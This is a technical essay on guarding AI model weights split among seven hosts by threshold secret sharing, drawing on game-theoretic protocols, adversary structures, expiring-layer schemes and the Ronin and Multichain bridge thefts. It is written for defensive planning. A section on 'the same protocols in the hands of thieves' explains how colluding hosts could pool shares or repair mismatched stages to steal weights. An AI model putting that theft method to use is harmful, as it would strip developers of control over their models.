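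### How many altruistic hosts secrecy needs

Altruistic hosts protect the weights by refusing to pool. The others cannot reach the threshold if there are fewer than m of them, so secrecy is certain when

a ≥ n − m + 1.

The running example requires 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 altruistic hosts. A threshold of two would require six, and a threshold of seven only one. These numbers follow from the definition of a threshold and do not depend on the BAR model or on anyone's payoffs.

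The condition is demanding because these hosts must not give up their shares at any time while the weights are worth stealing. Raising the threshold reduces the number of such hosts needed, but it also reduces availability.

The developer only has to know that enough hosts are altruistic, not which ones, but even that is hard to establish. Suppose each of the seven hosts is altruistic with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are altruistic is 35% if that probability is 0.3, 77% if it is 0.5 and over 99% if it is 0.8. Real hosts are unlikely to be independent. Seven companies in one country may all face the same court order, and a rise in the value of the model tempts all of them at once.

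A host's past conduct is weak evidence of its type, because a rational host that has never received a good enough offer behaves exactly like an altruistic one. The developer could test hosts with fake offers, but a host of any type will refuse an offer it suspects is a test.

In Martin's framework, the designer can list the possible ways of dividing the nodes into the three classes, which captures more detailed knowledge than a count. For instance, a developer might be confident that two particular universities will not both sell their shares, without being sure of either one.

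Uncertainty about who is altruistic also hampers thieves. Suppose that hosts are contractually obliged to report any proposal to pool shares, so an altruistic host always does. One host wants to steal the model and needs four partners from the other six. If it picks them at random and one of the six is altruistic, it has a 2/3 chance of approaching that host. If two are altruistic, the chance of approaching at least one is 14/15. One or two altruistic hosts cannot prevent pooling by themselves, but they can make it dangerous to organise. The protection is weaker if the organiser knows the other hosts well, as companies in the same industry often do.

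### Whether one honest party is enough

In *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty*, a recent paper on blockchains, Avarikioti, Sofikitis and Stefo (2026) require only one honest party. They assume that every validator, a node that votes on which transactions enter the shared ledger, is rational or Byzantine. Rational validators can collude and take bribes, which Aiyer and colleagues did not allow. The honest party is a node outside the group of validators that has no vote but stores and passes on every signed certificate. Nobody knows which node it is. The paper calls this assumption existential honesty.

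With seven validators, at most two are Byzantine and any five can certify a block of transactions. If corrupt validators certify two conflicting blocks, so that the same coins appear to go to two different people, the honest node passes both certificates to all the users. Each user waits long enough for any conflicting certificate to arrive, and accepts neither block if one does. No two honest users ever accept conflicting ledgers, whatever the validators do. However, users who have seen a conflict permanently stop accepting new blocks.

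The honest node in this scheme is altruistic in the BAR sense, and the result shows that very little altruism can be enough when cheating leaves a public trace. Any two groups of five validators drawn from the same seven share at least three members, so at least three validators must have signed both blocks. Their signatures prove that they misbehaved, and they lose their deposits.

Hosts that pool their shares leave no trace that an honest observer could report. Altruists can therefore protect secrecy only if they are hosts themselves, and one altruistic host is enough only if the threshold is seven.

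Avarikioti and colleagues also encounter the problem of getting rational parties to delete secrets. Validators that have left and withdrawn their deposits can sell signatures on a false history, and a user who has been offline too long cannot tell it from the true one. An earlier system avoided this by having honest validators erase their old keys, but Avarikioti and colleagues point out that a rational validator has no reason to do so. A rational former host similarly has no reason to erase its share of the model weights.

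### The demand for no regrets

Some theorists wanted a stronger guarantee than the BAR model offers, under which following the protocol is a rational node's best choice whoever the Byzantine nodes are and whatever they do, so that it never has cause for regret. One such standard, (k,t)-robustness, also covers coalitions of rational nodes. In *Regret Freedom Isn't Free*, Wong, Levy and colleagues (2011) proved that no useful protocol can meet this standard if sending a message lowers a node's payoff and the node cannot prove that it sent one.

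The proof starts from the fact that in any protocol that achieves something, some node has to send a message before it has received any. The recipient may be a Byzantine node that crashed at the start, in which case the sender used resources on a message that did no good and, in hindsight, should not have sent it. Any node might be the crashed one, so the only protocol that no node could regret following is one in which nobody sends anything.

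More information about the Byzantine nodes helps surprisingly little. If everyone knows who they are but not what they will do, the rational nodes have to stop communicating with them. The rational nodes may regret even that, because a Byzantine node might have rewarded a message with something worth more than the cost of sending it. If everyone knows what the Byzantine nodes will do but not who they are, the original proof still works whenever the Byzantine nodes crash at the start.

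Wong and colleagues propose that rational nodes should instead choose the best action given how they expect Byzantine nodes to behave, and accept that those expectations may be wrong. They compare this to a trader who buys shares knowing that the price may fall. The service must still withstand any Byzantine behaviour, since the expectations only determine whether rational nodes are willing to take part.

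Wong and colleagues work out two versions for a service in which each node needs contributions from most of the others in every round. In the first, rational nodes prepare for the worst case, as in the 2005 model, but can also form coalitions. With seven nodes, one of them Byzantine, coalitions of up to two, and a gain next round valued at 90% of the same gain now, cooperation is stable if a node gains at least 31 times as much from a successful round as it loses on a message. In the second, rational nodes assign probabilities to what Byzantine nodes will do, such as the chance that each crashes in any round. Wong and colleagues present both versions as illustrations and do not claim that either describes what people really expect.

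Wong and colleagues' criticism applies mainly to hosts that run the model on shares. These hosts may have to exchange gigabytes for every token, so a host could well regret sending its part to a partner that had crashed. A developer could avoid this problem by relaying the traffic and paying for what it receives, because the proof assumes that no trusted party monitors communication. The criticism applies less to hosts that pool their shares, because sending a share costs very little compared with the value of the model. Wong and colleagues also note that the known (k,t)-robust protocols are for games such as secret sharing, where players care only about the outcome. Their theorem is therefore a weak reason to abandon the stricter standard for secrecy.

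The alternative they propose does affect how a developer should think about deterrence. In the condition G < p × L, a host acts on its own estimate of p, which may differ from the true value. With the earlier figures of a $200 million gain and a $1 billion loss, a host refuses if it puts the chance of discovery above 20%. A host that thinks each of its four partners has a 10% chance of reporting the plan puts the overall chance at 34% and refuses. Another host with the same payoffs that puts each partner's chance at 5% gets an overall chance of about 19% and joins.

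## What can be guaranteed against a profit-seeking coalition helped by hostile hosts

The BAR model counts colluding hosts as Byzantine, so if two of the seven hosts serve a hostile state and three companies join them in a theft for money, it treats all five as Byzantine. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) proposed a standard that treats the two groups separately, allowing for a coalition of up to k rational parties and up to t others whose preferences are unknown.

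Like Halpern and Teague, they studied parties who want to reconstruct a secret together. Hosts of model weights are supposed never to do this, so applying their results to hosts is an extrapolation, and only part of the theory still applies.

### Resilience, immunity and robustness

Let σ be the list of strategies that a protocol recommends, one for each party, and let u_i(σ) be party i's expected payoff when everyone follows them. For a group C, σ_C means the strategies recommended to its members, and σ_−C those recommended to everyone else.

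A protocol is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k parties can gain by deviating together. For every such coalition C, every alternative plan τ_C and every member i of C,

u_i(σ_C, σ_−C) ≥ u_i(τ_C, σ_−C).

When k is 1, this condition is a Nash equilibrium. For larger coalitions it is demanding, because a protocol fails it even if only one coalition member gains and the rest lose. Abraham and colleagues wanted to cover cases in which one party controls the others by hijacking their machines, threatening them or promising them payment.

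The definition must also allow members of a coalition to talk to each other. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) added this requirement in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* after finding games in which it matters. In one, a player can either pass for a sure payoff of 1 or guess another player's secret bit, winning 5 if right and losing 5 if wrong. A blind guess averages 0, so the player passes. But the player who knows the bit shares the guesser's winnings half the time, and so has a reason to reveal it.

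A protocol is t-immune if no group of up to t parties can make the others worse off. For every such group T, every plan τ_T and every party i outside T,

u_i(σ_−T, τ_T) ≥ u_i(σ).

Suppose the seven hosts earn fees only while the model is running. If two hostile hosts go silent, five shares remain and nobody else loses money. If three go silent, the service stops. The arrangement is therefore 2-immune but not 3-immune against silence.

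The combined standard, (k,t)-robustness, requires that no coalition of up to k rational parties gains by deviating, whatever up to t others do. For every coalition C and every separate group T within these sizes, all plans φ_C and τ_T, and every member i of C,

u_i(σ_−T, τ_T) ≥ u_i(σ_−(C∪T), φ_C, τ_T).

On the left, the coalition follows the protocol, and on the right it deviates. The hostile group follows the same plan on both sides, which may include helping the coalition. The 2007 definition also requires t-immunity. Cryptographic protocols usually meet a slightly weaker version, in which a party may gain up to a small amount ε by deviating, because there is always a tiny chance of guessing a key.

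Hostile parties in this theory can be rational. Abraham and colleagues point out that t-immunity is equivalent to letting nature choose up to t players and change their preferences. A developer could therefore narrow the possible preferences, for example by assuming that a hostile host wants either to have a private copy of the model or to see it published.

### Why the threshold must exceed k + t

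If there are no hostile parties, the threshold m must be greater than k. Otherwise the coalition could reconstruct the secret on its own and would not need the protocol. With hostile parties, Abraham and colleagues replace this condition with

k + t < m,

because the t hostile parties can always send their shares to the coalition. They may do this for nothing, and no protocol can prevent it.

In the running example, two hostile hosts and two rational ones have four shares between them and learn nothing. A third rational host would give them the fifth share they need to steal the model. Without any hostile hosts, stealing it would take five rational ones.

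The threshold cannot be too high either, or hostile parties could prevent the others from getting the secret when they are entitled to it. A silent party costs the others one share. A lying party costs them two, because they need an extra correct share to identify the false one. If all k + t parties might lie, the others can be sure of reconstructing the secret only if

m ≤ n − 2k − 2t.

Since m must be at least k + t + 1, there must be at least 3(k + t) + 1 parties.

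Two tools reduce this number. The first is cryptography, which lets each party prove that its message is correct, so the others discard a lie and it does no more harm than silence. The second is a threat that everyone will stop, and nobody will learn the secret, if anyone misbehaves. The threat influences only rational parties, and each of them then deprives the others of one share fewer. Abraham and colleagues' four results correspond to the four combinations of using or not using each tool.

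| Cryptography | Threat of stopping | Highest threshold | Fewest parties | Seven hosts, two of them hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | n − 2k − 2t | 3k + 3t + 1 | No coalition, threshold three |
| No | Yes | n − k − 2t | 2k + 3t + 1 | No coalition, threshold three |
| Yes | No | n − k − t | 2k + 2t + 1 | Coalition of one, threshold four |
| Yes | Yes | n − t | k + 2t + 1 | Coalition of two, threshold five |

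The last row matches the running example, where only a threshold of five works. With a threshold of four, two hostile hosts and two rational ones could reconstruct the model, and with a threshold of six, two hostile hosts could stop the service by not responding.

With only one hostile host, the last row allows a coalition of four if the developer raises the threshold to six, but at most three if the threshold stays at five.

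These numbers depend on a public-key infrastructure, meaning a reliable way to know which public key belongs to whom. Abraham and colleagues proved in 2007 that without one, some tasks are impossible with k + 3t parties or fewer, even with cryptography. With two hostile hosts and a coalition of two, a developer without this infrastructure might need nine hosts. The developer can easily provide it by collecting and distributing the keys when it signs the contracts.

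Messages must also arrive on time. Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, proved that if there is no limit on delays, the general requirement rises to more than 4(k + t) parties. Seven hosts could then tolerate only one profit-seeking or hostile host. The requirement rises because the other hosts can't tell a host whose messages are delayed from a hostile host that sent nothing, so they must be able to finish without it. A developer can set deadlines instead, but will sometimes treat a slow, loyal host as faulty.

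### A model in which nobody is honest

Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos independently studied the same problem in *Rationality and Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Party Computation* (2006). In their mixed-behaviour model, every party is either rational or controlled by a single adversary that may do anything. The parties want to compute a result from their private inputs. Each rational party wants to learn the result and would prefer that the other rational parties did not.

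In the protocol, each party first commits to its input by publishing it in a locked form that it cannot change later. The parties then use multi-party computation to produce fresh shares of either the true result or zero, with equal probability, and nobody can tell which. To make the computation verifiable, each party sends with every message a proof that it followed the instructions, and the proof reveals nothing else.

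Next, all the parties broadcast their new shares simultaneously. If the shares give a real result, the protocol ends. If they give zero, the round was only a test. The parties then try again if everyone sent a valid share, and otherwise stop for good.

A party that withholds its share in a test round therefore never learns the result. In a real round, it would gain from withholding only if the other parties' published shares fell one short of the threshold. The threshold is low enough to prevent this. With seven parties, it is ⌈7/2⌉ = 4, and the adversary may control up to ⌈7/2⌉ − 2 = 2 parties. At least five parties are then rational, so if one withholds its share, the other four still publish enough for everyone to learn the result. Since withholding cannot make a party the only one to learn the result, the protocol works however much a party would value that. Halpern and Teague had left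 open whether any protocol could work without knowing how much parties value it.

An adversary with three of the seven parties could break the protocol by giving its shares to one rational party. That party would then have four shares, including its own, and could leave with the result. The other three rational parties would have only three shares and would learn nothing. Abraham and colleagues allow for the same danger, and the limit is the same as k + t < m when k is 1.

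A higher threshold makes a secret harder to steal, but it also makes the exchange depend more on each rational party's cooperation. Raising the threshold to five would leave the protocol safe against only one hostile party. If two were hostile, the exchange would need the shares of all five rational parties, and any of them might gain by withholding.

To discourage side deals, the protocol has rational parties stop taking part if another rational party contacts them privately. This makes it easy to disrupt, and Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos acknowledge that one malicious party can make everyone abort.

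A bigger problem for model weights is their assumption that a rational party's payoff does not depend on what the adversary learns, because the adversary has no predictable goal. For hosts, this would mean that a company minds if a rival gets the stolen model but not if a foreign intelligence service does. Some companies might feel this way, since an intelligence service is unlikely to compete for their customers. But a hostile host could also publish the weights, which would make the company's stolen copy much less valuable. The adversary model leaves out both this loss and the developer's.

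### A few parties who always reveal their shares

In *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (2009), Ong, Parkes and colleagues instead assumed that most parties are rational and a few are honest, meaning that they follow the protocol even against their own interest, "whether out of altruism or laziness". Their model has no malicious parties. The aim was again for everyone to learn the secret.

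With seven parties and a threshold of five, the protocol has two stages. The first four parties reveal their shares. The last three then reveal theirs, but only if all of the first four did.

A rational party in the first stage knows that if it withholds its share, the last three parties will withhold theirs and it will learn nothing. If it reveals its share, it will learn the secret as long as at least one of the last three is honest. Each of those three can reconstruct the secret from the four published shares and its own. A rational one may then withhold its share, but an honest one will publish it, which gives everyone the fifth share.

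If each party is honest with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that no honest party is in the second stage is

(1 − q)^(n − m + 1).

In the running example, the probability of failure is 34% if q is 0.3 and 12.5% if q is 0.5. The protocol works better in large groups. With 100 parties, a threshold of 50 and only a 10% chance that any given party is honest, it fails with a probability of about 0.5%.

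The first-stage parties must also value learning the secret enough to accept that others will learn it. Ong and colleagues express this as the ratio of the value a party places on learning the secret to its total loss from everyone else learning it. If we ignore the tiny chances of guessing the secret or forging a share, this ratio must exceed 1 divided by the probability that the second stage contains an honest party. When q is 0.3, the ratio must exceed about 1.5.

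This protocol does not need all parties to send their messages at the same time, unlike those of Halpern and Teague and of Abraham and colleagues. It works over an ordinary broadcast channel and can take just two rounds. This makes it more practical for any group to combine its shares, including a group that isn't allowed to.

### What carries over to hosts

The condition k + t < m applies unchanged to hosts because it follows from how threshold sharing works. If a coalition and its hostile helpers hold at most four of the seven shares, they have nothing to sell, so the developer does not need to know their payoffs, catch them or collect a penalty. If they hold five, the developer has to rely on G < p × L for every rational member.

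This requires less than having three altruistic hosts, because the hosts outside the coalition may be rational, so long as they stay out of it. But the developer needs some reason to believe they will stay out, and the theory takes k as given. Abraham and colleagues justify a limit on k by saying that large coalitions are difficult to form and coordinate. This may be true of thousands of strangers on a file-sharing network, but it is less convincing for seven companies in one industry, particularly if a hostile host is willing to organise them.

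For secrecy, then, (k,t)-robustness is a more detailed version of the non-collusion assumption. The developer assumes that at most two hosts are hostile and that at most two others will join them. The added detail lets the developer revise the assumption when it learns more about the hosts. For instance, if it discovers that a third host is under state control, it can tolerate only one other host joining the hostile ones, rather than two.

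The upper limits on the threshold apply only to availability, so they matter to a developer whose hosts run the model but are irrelevant to theft. The results that depend on the threat of stopping also need adjustment, because they assume that the parties want the output. When hosts run a model for a user, only the user gets the output, so the threat to a host would have to be the loss of its fees.

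The definitions compare only the hosts' payoffs, so they do not measure secrecy or count the developer's losses. If five hostile hosts published the weights and the developer had to keep paying the other two, those two would be no worse off, and the arrangement could still count as immune. A developer should therefore check k + t < m separately, even with a proof that its protocol is robust.

The vocabulary can also mislead. Abraham and colleagues use "altruists" to mean people who would be glad for more parties to learn the secret, and count them among the t parties with unexpected preferences. Among hosts of model weights, such people would be hostile. The honest parties in Ong and colleagues' model likewise help others learn the secret, which a loyal host must never do. Abraham and colleagues cite a study of Gnutella in which the top 1% of sharing computers provided nearly half of all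 responses. Such generosity keeps a file-sharing service going, but it could help cause a leak if the files were shares of model weights.

### The same protocols in the hands of thieves

The last-round problem protects the developer when the thieves are rational, but each of these protocols overcomes it. A protocol that gets rational parties to reconstruct a secret fairly would also work for hosts that want to steal the weights.

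Suppose that five hosts want to pool their shares. In the basic version of Abraham and colleagues' protocol, a trusted go-between collects the shares. In each round, it gives the hosts new shares that are genuine with probability α and otherwise encode zero. The hosts then exchange them without knowing which kind they have. A host that withholds its share gets the model alone with probability α, and otherwise ends the exchange with nothing. It has no reason to cheat if

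α ≤ (V_all − V_none) / (V_best − V_none),

where V_all is the model's value to the host if all five get it, V_none is what the host has if nobody does, and V_best is its best possible outcome. If the model is worth $50 million to a host when all five have it and $200 million when it has the only copy, α can be as high as 1/4. The exchange then takes four rounds on average.

The hosts can replace the go-between with multi-party computation, and the developer only has to issue shares once. But the protocol assumes that the hosts can verify one another's original shares, using either signatures or check values from the developer.

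The protocol of Abraham and colleagues works even for two parties. Halpern and Teague had claimed that this was impossible, but Abraham and colleagues argue that the claim wrongly assumes a party always knows when it is sending a useful share, which is not the case in their protocol. With cryptography and a small tolerance ε, two rational parties can therefore both learn the secret, so two-server systems such as Li and Zhang's cannot rely on mutual distrust between the servers.

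Recruiting a sixth host already removes the chance of sole possession. Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos's random tests would also give each of the six a reason to send its share, because withholding it in a test round would end the exchange. The conspirators would not need to know how much each of them would value sole possession.

A hostile host willing to give its share away can also solve the last-round problem, depending on when it sends the share. Suppose four companies and an activist have exactly the five shares they need. If the activist sends its share to everyone at the start, each company still needs the other three companies' shares. Any of them could still become the only company with a copy by withholding its own share while the others send theirs, so the problem remains, but in a smaller group.

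The activist could instead promise to publish its share once all four companies have sent theirs. A company that withholds its share then has at most four and cannot recover the model. Sending its share never leaves a company worse off, and leaves it better off if the other three send theirs. This is the second stage of Ong and colleagues' protocol, with the activist as the honest party. The companies have to believe the promise, since the activist could add its own share to their four and keep the model for itself. They might reasonably trust someone who sincerely wants everyone to have the model more than they trust one another.

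If four hostile hosts gave away their shares, a single company could add its own share and reconstruct the model without any exchange, as in the attack that Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos had to rule out.

### Paying conspirators to betray one another

Recent work on blockchains uses (k,t)-robustness to break up harmful coalitions, which is closer to the developer's purpose. *STAKE* (Naderi and Gramoli, 2026) describes a protocol to stop attackers from spending the same coins more than once. With seven participants, it allows for up to four attackers, at most two of them Byzantine. Every participant puts down a deposit. If Byzantine participants try to recruit rational ones, a rational participant can pretend to join, collect the attackers' contradictory signed messages and submit them as proof of fraud. The attackers then lose their deposits, and participants who betrayed them are rewarded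 from that money.

All participants submit encrypted messages before anyone opens them, so the attackers cannot tell who has betrayed them until it is too late. If the attack has already split the ledger, the honest participants can still use the evidence to agree on one version.

A developer could offer a similar reward, but pooling shares produces no contradictory messages, so a betrayer would need other evidence, such as a recorded invitation or another host's share. The report would also have to arrive before the thieves complete the exchange. Otherwise, a betrayer could keep its copy of the weights and still claim the reward.

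The more attackers there are, the smaller each deposit can be, because a betrayer receives the deposits of all the others. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh (2026), in *SNARE*, a work in progress on a related protocol, calculate that deposits of less than 0.5% of the attackers' gain can be enough when there are many attackers. With five attackers, a betrayer could collect only four deposits. If the model is worth $200 million to each host and a betrayer has to give it up, each deposit would need to be more than $50 million. At least one of the attackers must also be rational, because a hostile host may not want the reward.

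Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh also identify a range in which their protocol needs no deposits. The smallest case has six participants and requires five signatures for a decision. Any two groups of five share at least four members, so two conflicting decisions would need at least four participants to sign both. Three attackers cannot produce conflicting decisions, whatever their motives. Model weights have the same kind of protection as long as k + t < m.

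## The case for planning only for the worst case

To use the condition k + t < m, a developer has to estimate t, the number of hostile hosts, and k, the number that would join them for profit. Estimating k means guessing what companies would do for money. Cryptographers usually avoid this by counting every host that an attacker might control, by whatever means, and setting the threshold above that number. They assume that the attacker will use all of these hosts as harmfully as possible, and they don't take contracts, reputations or fines into account.

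Planning for the worst case suits model weights because a leak is permanent, and deterrence that nearly always works may still fail eventually. If penalties gave a 99% chance each year that hosts would not pool their shares, the chance of ten years without a leak would be about 90%. Penalties also don't prevent leaks that a host doesn't choose. An intruder who takes over a host's servers can copy its share however much the host stands to lose.

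If an attacker can control at most t hosts, a threshold of t + 1 keeps the weights secret whatever those hosts' motives. A higher threshold reduces availability, so with seven hosts, only a threshold of four keeps the weights secret if any three hosts pool their shares and recoverable if any three withhold them.

### Lists of hosts that could fall together

With a single number, all groups of the same size count the same, but real hosts are rarely interchangeable. Suppose hosts A, B and C are subject to one state, D and E are subject to another, and F and G are each the only host in their country. One attacker is much more likely to control A, B and C than A, D and F.

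An adversary structure replaces the number with a list of the sets of hosts that one attacker might control. Here the list is {A, B, C}, {D, E}, {F} and {G}, and all their subsets. If the hosts only store shares, the developer needs to check that no set on the list can rebuild the model. A threshold of four would pass this check, as long as the two states and the lone hosts never cooperate with one another.

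Running the model on shares is more demanding, because the hosts must also get the right answer. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-Party Computation* (Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, 1999) starts from two conditions that Hirt and Maurer had proved earlier. If the attacker can only read what the hosts he controls hold, secure computation of any function is possible exactly when no two sets on the list together include every host. If he can also make those hosts cheat, no three sets may together include every host. Both conditions assume that the attacker has unlimited computing power and that the hosts get no outside help.

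The example meets both conditions. Even the three largest sets, {A, B, C}, {D, E} and {F}, leave out G, so the hosts could run the model correctly while A, B and C all cheated. A developer who knew only that up to three hosts might cheat, and not which ones might cheat together, would need at least ten hosts, three more than in the example.

The list can change when the developer learns something new. If D, F and G use the same remote-administration software, one flaw would expose all three. The developer then adds {D, F, G} to the list, and the three sets {A, B, C}, {D, E} and {D, F, G} together cover all seven hosts. The hosts can tolerate this if they have a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message, and accept a tiny probability of error. Under those conditions, the list only has to contain no two sets that together cover all the hosts, and this list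 meets that requirement.

If any two of the original four groups might cooperate, the list includes both {A, B, C, D, E} and {F, G}. Those two sets cover all the hosts, so the hosts need help, such as Beaver triples prepared by the developer, to withstand even an attacker who only reads.

Fitzi and colleagues proved that for some lists, the work in any protocol grows exponentially with the number of parties. This hardly matters for seven hosts, which can form only 128 groups. The developer's difficulty is in knowing which groups to list.

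### Leaking, cheating and going silent

A hostile host may do less than it could. In passive corruption, the host is semi-honest and the attacker reads all its data. In active corruption, the attacker also controls what the host does. Fitzi and colleagues allow both by splitting each entry on the list into actively corrupted hosts and passively corrupted ones. For instance, a state might tamper with A's results while only copying data from B and C.

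Hirt and Mularczyk (2020), in *Efficient MPC with a Mixed Adversary*, also include hosts that the attacker can shut down but not read. If tₐ hosts cheat, tₚ only leak and t_f stop, the parties can compute any function with no chance of error exactly when

3tₐ + 2tₚ + t_f < n.

For seven hosts, the left-hand side can be at most six, so the hosts can tolerate two that cheat, three that leak, six that merely stop, or one of each kind. Earlier protocols for such mixtures were impractical because the communication for each multiplication grew with the sixth power of the number of parties. Doubling the parties multiplied that communication by about 64, whereas in Hirt and Mularczyk's protocol it only doubles it.

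The formula gives cheating the greatest weight because cheating can make the answer wrong. When the threat is theft of stored shares, a host that leaks is as dangerous as one that cheats, because pooling shares requires only passive corruption. The developer therefore needs tₐ + tₚ < m.

### Seven hosts in four jurisdictions

To see how much the grouping matters, assume that each of the two states, and each of F and G, independently has a 5% chance of turning hostile while the weights are worth stealing. Assume too that all hostile hosts cooperate. The 5% figure is only illustrative.

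Five or more hosts can turn hostile in two ways. Both states may turn hostile, which has a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%. Otherwise, the first state and both lone hosts must turn hostile while the second state does not, which adds about 0.01%, for a total of 0.26%. If all seven hosts were independent, the probability would be 0.0006%, more than 400 times lower. A developer that assumed seven separate companies were independent would therefore badly underestimate its risk.

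The developer could reduce the risk by requiring shares from at least three jurisdictions as well as from five hosts. One way is to split each weight into two random-looking numbers that sum to it. The developer shares the first number among the seven hosts with a threshold of five. It shares the second among the four jurisdictions with a threshold of three, giving hosts in the same jurisdiction identical shares. Hosts A to E can then recover the first number but not the second, so they learn nothing about the weight. Each host has to store twice as much.

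This rule cuts the chance of theft to 0.036%. The table compares it with plain thresholds. The last column is for the case where hostile hosts stop responding.

| Shares needed | Chance of theft | Chance that the service stops |
|---|---|---|
| Any four | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Any five | 0.26% | 5.5% |
| Any five from at least three jurisdictions | 0.036% | 5.7% |
| Any six | 0.024% | 10% |

Losing A, B and C leaves four hosts, which stops the service under either five-share rule and accounts for most of the risk in both rows. Under the jurisdiction rule, losing F and G also stops the service, because the remaining five hosts are in only two jurisdictions. The sevenfold reduction in the chance of theft justifies this small added risk. Requiring six shares gives slightly better secrecy but nearly doubles the chance of an interruption, because losing D and E is then enough to cause one.

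The results depend heavily on the four groups being independent. If the two states were allies that always turned hostile together, still with a 5% chance of doing so, the risk of theft with a plain threshold of five would rise from 0.26% to 5%. Under the jurisdiction rule it would be about 0.5%.

### Shares and layers that expire

A list of hosts that could all be compromised has to cover the whole period in which the weights are valuable. A share copied in March still works in December, so an intruder can collect five shares by breaking into five hosts one after another, without ever controlling two at once.

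The developer can prevent this by replacing the shares regularly. In the earlier example with three hosts and a threshold of two, the secret was 7 and the line was 7 + 3x, so host 1 held 10. If the developer switches to 7 + 5x, host 2's new share is 17, which is 6 modulo 11. A thief who combines host 1's old share with host 2's new one gets 3 instead of 7. He now needs two shares from the same period, as long as the hosts erase their old ones.

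Fresh shares don't make running a model on shares any faster. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, from a team at Pluralis Research, applies a similar idea to participants that hold ordinary, readable layers. The model is split into S consecutive stages, each a block of layers, and R copies of every stage run on different computers. The attacker is a participant who keeps leaving and rejoining under new names until he has held every stage. If he owns a fraction p of the computers and the system assigns them at random, his chance of success after T time steps is about (pRT)^S while that figure is small, and approaches 1 as T grows.

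To stop a thief who takes the stages at different times, neighbouring stages regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. In a toy model, the first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so the whole model multiplies by 30. The stages agree on a random number, say 2. The first stage multiplies its weight by 2 and the second divides its weight by 2, giving 12 and 2.5, whose product is still 30. If the next random number is 4, the weights become 48 and 0.625, and the product is again 30. But a thief who took the first stage at 12 and the second at 0.625 has a model that multiplies by 7.5.

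The real scheme uses random matrices instead of single numbers, and participants discard each matrix after applying it. In tests on two small language models, Qwen 2.5 (half a billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (a billion), the models predicted text as well after 10,000 changes as before. At lower numerical precision, rounding errors built up until the models became unusable, but applying the changes to a high-precision copy kept on disk fixed the problem.

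For the Llama model, a change every 30 seconds increased response time by 3%, network traffic by 0.1% and graphics memory by 10%. During training, changes every 100 steps added 1.6% to the running time and less than 1% to memory use. These overheads are trivial compared with those of computing on secret shares, which takes minutes per token.

A thief with mismatched stages could try to repair them by further training. When the team did this with the Llama model, it took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch. If that fraction held for a model that cost $200 million, the thief would have to spend $120 million, though a better repair method might cost less. The thief could also try to work out the missing matrices by observing the same input pass through the model at two different times. The team considers this impractical and easy to prevent, but a hostile host with an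 accomplice among the customers would have an obvious way to attempt it.

### Why the attacker's share must be small

A participant knows the latest matrix, so he can match stages that are one time step apart. In a standard language model, some weights in every stage depend on the matrices at both of its boundaries, so all the stages must be converted to the same time step. The attacker therefore needs all S stages from within three consecutive steps, so that he can convert them to the middle one.

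His chance of holding a particular stage at some point in three steps is about 3pR. For all S stages it is (3pR)^S, and T steps contain T − 2 such windows, so his overall chance is roughly

(T − 2)(3pR)^S.

In a network without those double dependencies, the attacker only has to match neighbouring stages in pairs, which is far easier given enough time.

Suppose there are 20 stages, ten copies of each, and a change every 30 seconds for a year, or about a million steps. The approximation 3pR is too high when p is large, so these figures use the exact expression, 1 − (1 − p)^(3R), instead.

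| Attacker's share of the computers | Chance of a complete model within a year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | Less than 1 in 10²⁴ |
| 1% | About 2 in a million |
| 2% | About 13% |
| 3% | Almost certain |

The team advises keeping 3pR below about 0.2, which here means p below 0.7%. Its stated security assumption is that most participants are honest, but in this example 97% would not be enough. The team's recommendations of keeping each computer at the same stage and making newcomers wait should improve the odds.

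Seven hosts would be far outside the safe range. If each supplied a seventh of the computers, one hostile host would have an 82% chance of holding each of the 20 stages at some point in the first three steps, which take 90 seconds. The state that controls A, B and C would have a 93% chance of holding all 20 stages in the first step, when there is nothing to match.

A developer that knows its hosts would not assign stages at random and could give each host fixed layers. The changing matrices would then hinder an intruder who broke in to one host after another, but not hosts that pooled their layers on the same day. Five of the seven hosts would together have five-sevenths of the model in working order and would need to train only the rest. Each additional host that joined would reduce the training needed to complete the model. The team also ran its tests on single machines, so they provide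 no evidence about how the scheme would work with real hosts.

### Thresholds that one party could meet

Cryptocurrency bridges show how a threshold can fail when its keys are less independent than they look. A bridge holds deposits on one blockchain while its users trade equivalent tokens on another, and it releases the deposits only if enough key-holders approve. As with secret-shared weights, an attacker must compromise enough holders to reach the threshold.

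The Ronin bridge, which served the online game Axie Infinity, required approval from five of nine validators, as Fortune (2022) reported. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine, so anyone who broke into Sky Mavis needed only one more validator's key.

According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the same systems gave access to that fifth key. When Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic in November 2021, the Axie DAO, which ran another validator, let it sign transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The following March, attackers tricked a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's network and used the old permission to obtain the fifth signature. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-linked currency. Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals and took six days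 to notice the theft.

The FBI valued the theft at $620 million and attributed it to hackers linked to the North Korean government (UPI, 2022). No penalty on the validators would have helped, because none chose to steal. Sky Mavis had much to lose and promised to repay its users, partly from its own assets and its team's personal funds. An accurate list of the keys that a single breach could expose would have revealed the danger, since one company's systems could supply all five signatures. After the theft, Sky Mavis planned to require eight of nine approvals and to add more validators, though adding validators helps only if different people control them.

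Control of the Multichain bridge was even less divided than control of Ronin. Its node servers were supposed to control the deposits jointly through multi-party computation. In the High Court of Singapore's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), the claimant said the bridge's terms described these nodes as "incapable of one-person control". On 7 July 2023, someone moved more than $127 million out of the bridge. The claimant argued that this was possible because the chief executive had ultimate control of the assets, and that the company had admitted this on Twitter. The company did not defend the case, so the judge relied mainly on the claimant's version of events and made no finding on its merits.

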